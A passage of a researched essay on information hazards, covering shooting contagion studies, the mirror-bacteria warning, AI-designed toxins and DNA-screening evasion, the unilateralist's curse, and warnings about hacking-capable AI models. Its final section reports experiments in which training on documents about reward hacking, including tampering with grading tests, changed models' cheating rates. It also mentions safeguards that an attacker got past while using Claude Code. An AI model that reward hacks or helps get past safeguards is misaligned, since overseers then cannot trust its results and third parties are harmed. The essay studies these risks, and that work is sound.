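S is the average number of further killings that each killing sets off, so it is zero without contagion. The influence of each killing is greatest immediately afterward and then fades. For 176 mass killings with guns in the United States between 2006 and 2013, each of which left at least four people dead besides the killer, the best estimate of S was 0.30, with an average delay of 13 days. For 188 school shootings, the estimate was 0.22.

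Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion among shootings that killed three people or fewer, and suggested that these were too common to be sensational. But the estimate of S for those shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for the mass killings. It was not significant because its range of uncertainty ran from 0 to 0.62, so the result provides little evidence about whether smaller shootings are less contagious.

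The model detects killings that cluster in time, whatever the cause. The killings did not cluster geographically, which fits the idea that national news spreads the contagion, but the team did not test whether news coverage was responsible (The Trace, 2023).

In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* (2018), Lankford and Tomek studied the same 232 mass killings, including those without guns. They compared the real dates with 500 sets of random dates and found no short-term contagion. They also compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention. They did not rule out that people copy earlier killers over longer periods.

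Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that this test had little chance of detecting contagion. It mainly counted how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one. About 69% would do so if killings occurred at random, and about 71% would with contagion of the estimated size. For 232 killings, that is roughly 160 versus 165, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 7 in either direction. The percentages are close because the contagion model predicts extra killings in the first few days and fewer after a week, which largely cancel out by day 14. Using the number of days between killings, Towers and colleagues found that their model fitted better than random timing.

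Their criticism explains why Lankford and Tomek found no evidence of contagion, but it does not make the original estimate more precise. The plausible range for gun killings still ran from about one further killing for every eight killings to more than one for every two.

### Why rare events make the test hard

A larger sample would help, but researchers can only get one by changing what they count. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, used four American databases that contained between 92 and 2,669 shootings, depending on the definition and the years covered. They classed between 46% and 90% of the shootings as set off by earlier ones. Their method assumed a constant background rate and allowed a shooting to influence later ones for more than a year, so a gradual increase with some other cause could look like contagion.

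Researchers also lack a comparison group, because nearly every public mass shooting gets heavy coverage. Shootings cause coverage, so the two would rise together even if coverage had no effect on later shootings. In 2021, Fox and colleagues tried to separate the two effects and found that shootings increased coverage, but coverage had little detectable short-term effect on shootings.

The latest studies have not settled whether mass shootings are contagious. Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025), in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion*, found no prominent contagion among public mass killings, but some sign of a subtle effect. Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, divided 200 public shootings between 1966 and 2024 by whether the perpetrator survived. They estimated that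 each shooting with a surviving perpetrator set off 0.34 shootings in which the perpetrator died (interval 0.09 to 0.81). They suggest that trials and investigations keep survivors in the news for longer, although their model did not include news coverage.

Their estimate for the years since 2000 alone was about 0.25, and only 36 perpetrators had survived, so the finding for those years is based on about nine shootings. Diouane and Silver warn that with so few events a model can fit chance patterns.

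Individual cases give clearer evidence of copying. Diouane and Silver cite research on mass shooters whose own statements, or close similarities between the attacks, showed that they had taken an earlier shooter as a role model. Nearly 80% of them attacked more than a year after the role model, and the average gap was about eight years. A model that looks for clusters within two weeks would miss these attacks or count them as background. *When severe violence becomes a script* therefore argues that the studies do not directly contradict each other, since some test whether the overall rate rises after a shooting and others test whether one offender influenced another.

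Some critics want journalists to leave mass shooters anonymous. Route Fifty's *Mass Shootings in America Are Spreading Like a Disease* (2017) doubted that audiences would accept this, and described a milder proposal from the magazine *Mother Jones* to use the name sparingly, limit portraits and drop any photograph that might glorify the perpetrator. If Fox and colleagues are right, such rules would make little difference in the weeks after a shooting, but they could still matter over eight years, because a potential copycat needs someone to admire.

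### Does the analogy hold for dangerous capabilities?

People who argue for caution about dangerous biology or AI sometimes point to this research, and some of it applies to those fields. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues think coverage of a suicide method brings it more readily to mind for someone already considering suicide. Zawahiri's message suggests that American alarm about germ weapons had a similar effect on al-Qaeda. In both cases, publicity made one option more salient to people already considering an act of that kind.

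The effect of templates may carry over to attention hazards too, but more for reports of attacks than for warnings. A report of a real attack gives readers a person to identify with and steps to copy, while a scientist's warning that someone could misuse a technique gives them neither. *When severe violence becomes a script* cites a criminological finding that copying is more common in crimes such as theft, where the media can supply usable instructions, than in violence that expresses anger or despair. Attacks with germs or computer programs depend heavily on technique, so published instructions may matter more for them than for shootings.

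Far more people consider suicide than want to cause mass deaths with a germ. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a survey in which 9.4 million American adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. If a story led one in 100,000 of them to act, 94 people would do so. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world want to cause mass deaths with a germ, which is an invented figure. If a warning led the same proportion to act, there would be a 1% chance of an attack. That could still be serious. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be about 100, or 1 if only one attacker in a hundred could carry it out.

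Short-term contagion may be weaker for acts that take more skill and preparation. People can act on a suicidal crisis without training, equipment or colleagues, and the rise in suicides after a celebrity's death can appear within a day. Diouane and Silver note that a mass shooting takes planning and weapons, which may make it less subject to short-term contagion. A biological weapon takes far more preparation, and many people who feel a brief impulse to make one will lose interest long before they could finish. Software exploits are an exception because attackers can reuse them within days.

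The delay also limits what the statistics can show. Cohen held up his bag of sugar in November 1997, and Zawahiri wrote his message 17 months later. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded studies that followed deaths only over periods longer than two months, because imitation of suicide usually happens sooner. A study of biological weapons with the same cut-off would have missed al-Qaeda's programme, and there have been too few such programmes for a time series. The suicide research makes it plausible that coverage can prompt people to act, but its 13% figure can't be used to estimate how much a warning would raise the risk of a biological attack.

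Reporting guidelines may be more useful to people who write warnings than any of the percentages, because they describe an option between publicity and silence. A journalist can report a suicide without giving the method, and someone warning about a technology can likewise leave out the most promising route. But the method is sometimes the whole point of a technical warning, while a suicide story makes sense without it.

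## Warnings about dangerous biology

A scientist who warns of a danger that hardly anyone has noticed has to name it, and the name may be all that an attacker lacks. The case for keeping such warnings private, which might be called the signpost argument, depends on four claims:

1. Someone who could carry out the harm does not know about the option, or has not realised how dangerous it is.
2. The warning tells them.
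3. They act on it.
4. The harm they add exceeds the protection that the warning gives everybody else.

If the claims about ignorance, hearing and acting each have an even chance of being true, given that the ones before them are true, the chance that a warning leads anyone to act is one in eight. Zawahiri's message is evidence for the claims about hearing and acting, but it doesn't show whether al-Qaeda was capable.

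### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to notice or kill a mirror bacterium, and it could spread through people, animals and plants.

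On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called in the journal *Science* for nobody to create mirror bacteria unless research showed them to be safe. They estimated that the technology was at least a decade away. Alongside the article, they published the 299-page *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*. In its section "Rationale for Public Release", they concede that releasing the report "inevitably draws attention to a potentially destructive scientific development", and add that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it.

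The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria give two reasons for publishing despite the risk of drawing attention to them. First, many academics had long hoped to create mirror life, with support from public funders, so well-meaning scientists who didn't know of the danger would probably have made mirror bacteria eventually if nobody had objected. Second, a reckless group could not make them within a decade on its own, because that would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled people, a large budget and free access to specialised suppliers. It might succeed with unwitting help from respectable laboratories and funders. The group would learn little from the warning that it could use soon, and the people whose help it needed would learn of the danger.

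### Who did not know

By 2024, the danger of mirror life had been in print for 32 years. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject, Smith (2025) quoted two sources that anyone searching for dangerous ideas could have found: a 1992 letter to *Science*, which said that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life", and a 2010 *WIRED* article that made a similar point.

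Yet the people best placed to build a mirror bacterium had not grasped the danger. Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a meeting in February 2019 at which some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting projects for America's National Science Foundation to fund, and chose mirror bacteria. John Glass, who attended, recalls that nobody there was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease. A team that included the biochemist Kate Adamala then won about $4 million in grants. When asked about mirror germs for the *WIRED* article, even the geneticist George Church, who later signed the warning, first replied that they could not infect us, according to the essay *Biological risk from the mirror world*.

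The actors in this case who lacked the information but were capable of using it were therefore friendly. Telling them made the harm less likely, whereas the signpost argument usually implies that telling such actors makes it more likely.

Suppose, as an invented example, that without a warning there is a 30% chance that well-meaning scientists create mirror bacteria within 30 years and a 1% chance that somebody hostile does. If a warning cuts the first chance to 5% and doubles the second to 2%, the total falls from about 31% to about 7%. The warning would do more harm than good only if it raised the second chance above 26%. For a danger that no well-meaning person was going to create, doubling the hostile chance would only add risk, unless the warning also improved defences.

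Church is less confident that hostile people would struggle. Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism* (2026), quotes him as saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. If he is right, the chance of hostile use was higher than the report's authors thought, but so was the value of warning the scientists who publish such work. The barrier will also weaken if anyone makes a mirror bacterium, even one with built-in safeguards. Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that a trained person could remove such safeguards fairly easily.

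### Five years of private discussion

Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, began collecting research on catastrophic biological risks around 2016. In 2019 it started to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose biosecurity work included mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears about mirror life to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then consulted leading ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group asked experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence, but the experts couldn't.

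Before publishing, the group briefed officials at the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass also briefed a committee of synthetic biologists under embargo.

The scientists' private warning about mirror life resembles coordinated disclosure in software, except that officials had no equivalent of a patch to write. Keeping the warning private for years gave the scientists time to check whether they were wrong and to make sure governments and colleagues heard the news from them first. The drawback was that other laboratories were using public money to work towards mirror life throughout that time.

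### What followed

The public hardly reacted to the warning. *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* covered it the day it came out, but Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who had heard Glass's confidential briefing, told Zadeh she was shocked when "nobody really noticed it". Ten months later, Zadeh attended a panel on mirror life at a large synthetic biology fair in Paris. Most of the audience had heard the term only briefly or not at all, while about a third had read about it extensively. If much of the field missed the warning, many people who would misuse the information may have missed it too, though a hostile group needs only one member to notice it.

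Specialists responded much more strongly. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life. A conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris followed in June, and by October the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) counted hundreds of supporters of safeguards across the two meetings. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for agreed "red lines" and warned that falling costs would allow more people to try to create one. Scientists and regulators met again in Singapore on 28 September, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

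The National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Smith leads the fund, and scientists behind the warning helped to found it. The published proceedings record the opinions of individual speakers and do not endorse them. One speaker thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk, and others stressed how uncertain the whole subject was.

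The article in Think Global Health said that, as far as its writers' team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. This claim rests on their own knowledge of a small field. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, says that some laboratories "have articulated the goal" of building a mirror cell, but not whether they still hold it. Related work continues. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, defends research on a mirror-image component that could help to make medicines, while Glass says that success in this research would bring mirror life closer. Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported in *The New York Times* in July that Adamala's team had made simple cells that feed, grow and reproduce. These were not reported as mirror cells, but the Think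 Global Health article had said that progress on ordinary synthetic cells could one day supply a blueprint for mirror cells.

Nobody has publicly reported a rise in harmful interest since the warning, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. Zawahiri's message came to light only by luck, and a group that took up mirror bacteria in 2025 would have produced little by now. If the report is right about how hard they are to make, a harmful response could take decades to appear, whereas funders could withdraw their money within months.

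The protection may not last either. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that when the American government ended its three-year pause on certain risky virus experiments in 2017, a batch of papers appeared at once, as though the work had continued during the pause.

### Critics of the alarm

Víctor de Lorenzo, a Spanish biotechnologist, raised a different objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science about the dangers of synthesizing mirror bacteria*. The warning reminded him of Jon Beckwith, who in 1969 announced the first isolation of a gene and at the same time warned the public about genetic manipulation. De Lorenzo calls this the "firefighter-pyromaniac paradox", in which a scientist lights a fire, raises the alarm and then offers to put it out, drawing attention to their field. He also complained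 that nearly all the warning's authors came from the United States or its sphere of influence.

The description fits Adamala, who took money to work towards mirror life and then campaigned against it, but it fits Esvelt and Relman badly, because neither had been trying to build it. It also leaves open whether the danger is real, since people who work on a technology are often the first to understand its dangers and may gain from saying so. De Lorenzo's complaint about the authors matters more for what happens next. They replied in Think Global Health that colleagues worked in seven countries, including China, India and Brazil, but it will be harder to persuade every country to accept a restraint if most of its sponsors are American.

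Other critics doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, ranks it "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He argues that a mirror-image organism would face fierce competition from natural organisms and could not use most of their food. Researchers could settle the question by experiment only if they made the organism they have been warned not to make, although tests with single mirror molecules could reduce the uncertainty.

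If Ellington is right, the warning protects people from very little, but it hasn't helped terrorists either, because one who spent years on a mirror bacterium would end up with a weak germ. The main harm would be lost research and lost public patience. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, concedes that seizing on a dramatic moment is the only way to get real attention for biosecurity, but fears that it is becoming "the boy who cried wolf".

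### Two papers on AI and biology

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a 2022 commentary by Fabio Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, gave a warning but had less to offer defenders. A Swiss government laboratory had asked Urbina's company, which used AI to look for medicines, to consider how someone could misuse its technology. The company's model normally avoided toxic molecules, but for a thought experiment the researchers set it to look for them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the model predicted that some of the new ones would be more poisonous than those weapons. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

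"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" described how drug-discovery software could be used to design toxic molecules. It withheld the list of molecules but acknowledged that "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them." Readers still learned that the approach worked, at least on a computer, which speculation could not have confirmed.

The commentary probably added little danger. Anyone who runs a model designed to avoid poisons can see that it could be used to find them, so it is hard to identify a capable attacker who needed to be told. An attacker would still have to make the substance and survive doing so, and older chemical weapons already serve the purpose. But defenders could do little with the commentary beyond training chemists and controlling access to such models.

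In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* on a fixable weakness in the software that companies that make DNA to order often use to check for dangerous sequences. AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar even though it may still work. The Microsoft-led team generated more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and found that the software missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers told the software's makers privately and helped them write patches. The improved tools caught, on average, about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

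The researchers also restricted access to the data. Anyone who wants the sequences or the more sensitive code must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that checks who is asking and why. This limits the data hazard, which lies in the particular sequences that passed screening, but not the idea hazard, because the idea is in the published paper. An attacker can therefore learn that redesigned proteins can pass screening, but not which ones did. Restricted access also slows honest scientists who want to check the result, and it depends on the judgement of whoever approves the applications. Better screening makes no difference at a company that does not screen its orders.

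The signpost argument is weaker against the 2025 paper than it would have been a year earlier, because the patches came out before the paper did. The remaining 3% still matters because an attacker can try more than once.

### When to withhold

Lewis and colleagues argue that the risk of publishing depends on who the adversaries are. They conclude that no fixed list could sort biological facts into safe and dangerous ones, because most biology has both good and bad uses and each result builds on others already public. They warn that both secrecy and openness can backfire.

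Esvelt takes a stricter position on viruses that could cause pandemics. He told a US Senate subcommittee in 2022 that credibly identifying such a virus would in effect give it to many people, because many scientists could make one if they knew which to make. On this view, researchers should not look for these viruses, let alone publish a list. His 2018 article *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* also criticised news coverage of one experiment for spelling out its implications to anyone who had missed them.

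Esvelt has made his case about pandemic viruses in public without naming candidates. His part in the alarm over mirror bacteria follows from the same reasoning, though it looks inconsistent. Naming a pandemic virus would give a capable person the missing piece, whereas naming mirror bacteria leaves an attacker with a decade or more of work that no one has yet done.

Withholding information has political drawbacks. In a discussion of the mirror bacteria report on the day it appeared, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on catastrophic risks, wrote that biosecurity had until then seemed "cloaked in secrecy", so outsiders could not tell how serious its dangers were or feel any urgency about them. The commenter thought mirror bacteria gave outsiders a worst case that everyone could examine. Another member replied that heated public arguments over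 risky virus experiments had already done so. Kalra and colleagues call secrecy about mirror life "infeasible and destabilizing", because laboratories everywhere have the materials and a rival country could mistake silence for a weapons programme.

### When one optimist is enough

Even a good rule for withholding information needs someone to apply it, and often many people know the same dangerous fact. If any one of them can publish it, the one with the most favourable view of publishing decides for all of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It can arise even when nobody is reckless, because people who honestly estimate the value of publishing make different errors, and the largest error in favour of publishing determines the outcome.

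Suppose that publishing a certain result would do harm, with a value of −1 on some scale. Several scientists each estimate this value, with errors that follow a bell curve of standard deviation 1, and each publishes if the estimate is above zero. A single scientist wrongly publishes if the error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If N scientists judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84^N.

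| Scientists who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

To bring the chance for ten scientists back to 16%, each would have to hold off unless the estimated value exceeded about 1.1. The curse is milder if they make the same errors, for instance because they all trust the same mistaken paper, since they then amount to fewer than ten independent judges.

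Gregory Lewis, lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, asked in 2018 whether publishing a method for rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Other journals had rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. They may have had ordinary scientific reasons, but whatever their reasons, the rejections didn't prevent publication, because a paper needs only one willing journal.

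Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should lean towards doing what the group would do. They can compare their reasons, take a vote, or treat the silence of others who know the fact as evidence against speaking. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did something close to comparing reasons. They spent more than a year asking specialists to prove them wrong, and 38 people signed the resulting warning.

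Other experts' silence is weaker evidence against giving a warning if they never considered giving one. Relman found that something about the danger was new to every expert he consulted, so he could not infer from their earlier silence whether a warning was wise. Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person could then block a useful warning.

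## Warnings about dangerous AI

Companies that warn about a dangerous AI model have usually just built it and often mean to sell it, whereas scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone had made one. A company's warning could make things worse by prompting criminals to misuse the model or one like it, or other developers to try to build something more powerful. Later models could also pick up bad behaviour from the text of the warning.

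### The release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of the full size and withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many headlines simply called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

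OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had used OpenAI's published description to train and publish a model of the same size, with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Withholding the model had therefore delayed a capable imitator by about six months.

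The lack of misuse might mean that the staged release worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation is more likely, since GPT-2's prose tended to wander off the subject and little seems to have changed after the full release. But the fear of misuse was roughly right for better models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations, scams and fraud among the seven areas in which the company had caught people misusing its Claude models.

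### Publishing test results

Developers now test their models for specific dangerous skills, such as breaking into a computer network. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends such tests but warns that publishing the tests or their results could help attackers. A striking result could encourage investment in new weapons or hacking programmes. The paper compares this risk to the atomic bomb, which Bostrom also uses to illustrate idea hazards. Someone could also train a model on a test's questions and answers, or copy the techniques testers used to draw out a hidden ability.

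Competitors may also read the results, and a company that learns how far ahead a rival is may rush out its own model and spend less time on safety. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that developers tell each other when a model crosses a high threshold, without giving detailed scores, and share more only when they release the model. They still want results to reach regulators and the public, who could not otherwise judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate.

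*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a way to publish a test without its answers. Experts write questions on a sensitive subject and publish each answer only as a fingerprint, like the addresses on the German blocklist. A developer asks its model the questions, fingerprints the model's answers and checks whether they match. Outsiders could still guess answers, as someone did with that list, so each fingerprint is designed to take about a minute to compute on one core of an ordinary processor. At that speed, checking 10,000 possible answers would take about a week, but a language model that could narrow them to 100 likely ones would cut this to under two hours.

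Even if nobody cracks an answer, the questions show which subjects the experts consider dangerous. Bricman treats this as an attention hazard and cites Zawahiri's message, which he takes literally. He adds that visibly hiding the answers could provoke people into looking for them, as in the Streisand effect. He proposes mixing the dangerous questions with many harmless ones, but this weakens the test. If only a tenth of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% while getting all of the dangerous ones wrong.

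### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left nearly 3,000 files open to the public. One was a draft blog post warning that Mythos, an unreleased model, posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). The public therefore heard about the risks before Anthropic had announced any arrangement for dealing with them.

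In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, saying that the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release it to the public. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave early access to large technology, security and financial companies, and to dozens of organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became widely available. TechRadar's *Mythos enters the chat* reports that Anthropic could disclose roughly 1% of the findings, presumably because the owners of the software had not yet fixed the rest. An attacker could learn from the announcement that AI was good at finding flaws, but not where most of the flaws were.

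Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its results within days. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, a task the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

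In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the top level on its own scale of hacking ability. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. This is close to the threshold report that Shevlane and colleagues had suggested, except that OpenAI told everyone and not just other developers. Two days later the company began to release the model, first to selected organisations, in a form that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. Anthropic had withheld a whole model, whereas OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep only the advanced hacking abilities from other users.

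### Whether attackers responded

Attackers were already using AI before the public had heard of Mythos, so they did not need either company to tell them that it could help. According to TechRadar, someone used AI models that were already on sale to break into at least nine Mexican government organisations between November 2025 and February 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, generated and ran about three-quarters of the commands. The models' safety measures repeatedly slowed the attacker but did not stop the attack.

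On 11 May, about a month after the Mythos announcement, Google reported the first known case of a major criminal group using AI to discover a previously unknown software flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. CNA's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* mentions the case but does not connect it to the announcement. Rapid7 found that exploitation was already rising sharply in 2025, so a further rise in 2026 would not show that the warning caused it.

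A report by Anthropic gives some direct evidence about misuse of its own models, covering operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos class, where someone was using Claude's answers to train another model, a practice known as distillation. The report does not cover misuse that Anthropic missed, or people who heard the warning and turned to another company's model.

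Any effect the announcements had on attackers was probably small compared with the effect of the tools themselves. The signpost argument applies only to capable attackers who don't know about the option, and by April 2026 there cannot have been many who had never thought of using AI. The announcements could still have persuaded people who had given up on older models to try again. A researcher with early access told CNA that Mythos found more flaws from a weaker prompt than its predecessors did, so its users need less skill.

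### The charge that warnings are marketing

When a company warns that its product is dangerously good at something, the warning can also promote the product. Critics made this complaint about GPT-2, and TechRadar asked whether withholding Mythos was a marketing stunt. It answered that AI companies had long planned to hold back models that were too dangerous. Before Mythos, OpenAI had set up a restricted programme for the hacking abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex.

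The leaked draft does not settle the question, because Anthropic wrote it for publication and it shows only what the company planned to tell customers. What a company gives up is better evidence. Anthropic lost sales, at least for a time, by keeping Mythos from the public. OpenAI gave up less by warning about Astra, because the model went on sale to its first customers two days later, though the tighter safeguards may have put off some buyers.

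The danger can be real even if the company profits from describing it. The institute's tests confirmed that Mythos was a large advance, but also showed that Anthropic's announcement did not prove the model could defeat a well-protected network. Only tests by outsiders can check a company's claims independently of its interests, so publishing the results partly answers the charge.

Security specialists interviewed by CNA thought the reaction had gone too far, especially among politicians. One said AI had been finding more bugs than his team could handle "for months if not years", and that the difficulty was checking and fixing them. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, accepted that the model was a real advance but said what was known about its practical use did not justify the response. If they are right, the warning directed attention to finding bugs when the organisations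 at risk needed more people to fix them.

However, the warning also had some benefits for defenders. Officials in several countries met with banks to assess the risk, and bank technicians began working on scores of weaknesses. By early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. Glasswing's members needed access to the model to make their repairs, and they could have started privately, as in coordinated disclosure. But Anthropic could not have briefed every hospital and small business that needed to install updates faster, and a legislature would struggle to debate a rule if the reason for it were secret.

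### Warnings that recruit builders

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). Yudkowsky, who had deleted Roko's post from LessWrong, had spent two decades warning that such AI could kill everyone. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the British company DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

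Altman may have enjoyed portraying a critic as an accomplice, but there is evidence for parts of his claim. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, in 2010 through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run. In early 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Later that year, he told Elon Musk in an email, since revealed in a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that someone other than Google should do it first. He helped to found OpenAI that December.

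These founders believed the warning and, unlike the attackers in the signpost argument, meant no harm. Most of the biologists who heard about mirror bacteria stopped trying to make them, but they had little to gain from continuing and no powerful competitor to fear. A machine that could outthink humanity would also be immensely valuable. People who expect someone to build it anyway, and trust themselves more than their rivals, can conclude from the warning that they should build it first. Even if thousands of others conclude the opposite, a few founders with rich backers are enough to start a race.

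Other causes explain more of the investment in AI. In December 2012 Google paid $44 million for a company with three employees, led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, after an auction in which Microsoft and China's Baidu also bid. The bidders wanted its methods for recognising images, which had just won a competition by a wide margin. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, while working on translation. An essay by OpenAI's chief scientist attributes progress in AI mainly to increasing computing power. He says OpenAI realised this around 2017, after several projects improved steadily with scale, and then sought far more computing power than it had planned. He also calls for "extreme caution" in the same essay, so he was warning about AI while helping to build it.

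The warnings therefore probably had more influence on who founded DeepMind and OpenAI, and perhaps when, than on whether anyone would build powerful AI. Timing still matters, because if the same models would have arrived, hypothetically, three years later without Yudkowsky's influence, his warnings left the world three fewer years to prepare. But they also persuaded many researchers to work on AI safety, and some of that preparation might not have happened without them.

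### Models trained on warnings

A language model first learns to predict text from a training corpus, mostly web pages, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and behave well. The corpus includes novels about murderous computers and papers about how an AI might deceive its makers. A model trained on these texts might learn that AIs behave this way. Researchers call the result self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing aims the developers did not intend.

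In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an early test at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by some trick instead of doing what the user wanted. The researchers trained pretrained models on tens of millions of words of artificial documents. One set described a Claude that often cheated this way, and the other described a Claude that never did. Neither set contained examples of cheating. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. One of the other models showed no rise. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, though weaker effects sometimes remained.

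Soon afterwards, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *consider keeping your threat models private*, concluded that publishing descriptions of how AI might go wrong could make it more likely to go wrong. But the documents in the experiment described Claude by name, in far greater volume than any real warning, and presented the bad behaviour as fact. Typical warnings describe cheating as something an AI might do and someone should prevent.

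Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested something closer to ordinary text. They trained four versions of a small model, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied only the material about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with one good and one bad option, and asked what an AI assistant would do.

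| Training text about AI | Bad option chosen, questions based on articles | Bad option chosen, questions based on a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The artificial documents covered the scenarios in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so extra stories of bad behaviour made no difference on the textbook questions.

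A model that answered at random would choose the bad option half the time, and the model trained on ordinary text chose it only slightly less often. The experiment shows that text about AI can move such a model away from random answers, but gives little sign that ordinary text made it prefer to behave badly. The filter removed technical articles and science fiction along with the warnings, so the result doesn't show how much the warnings contributed. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour chose the bad option less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

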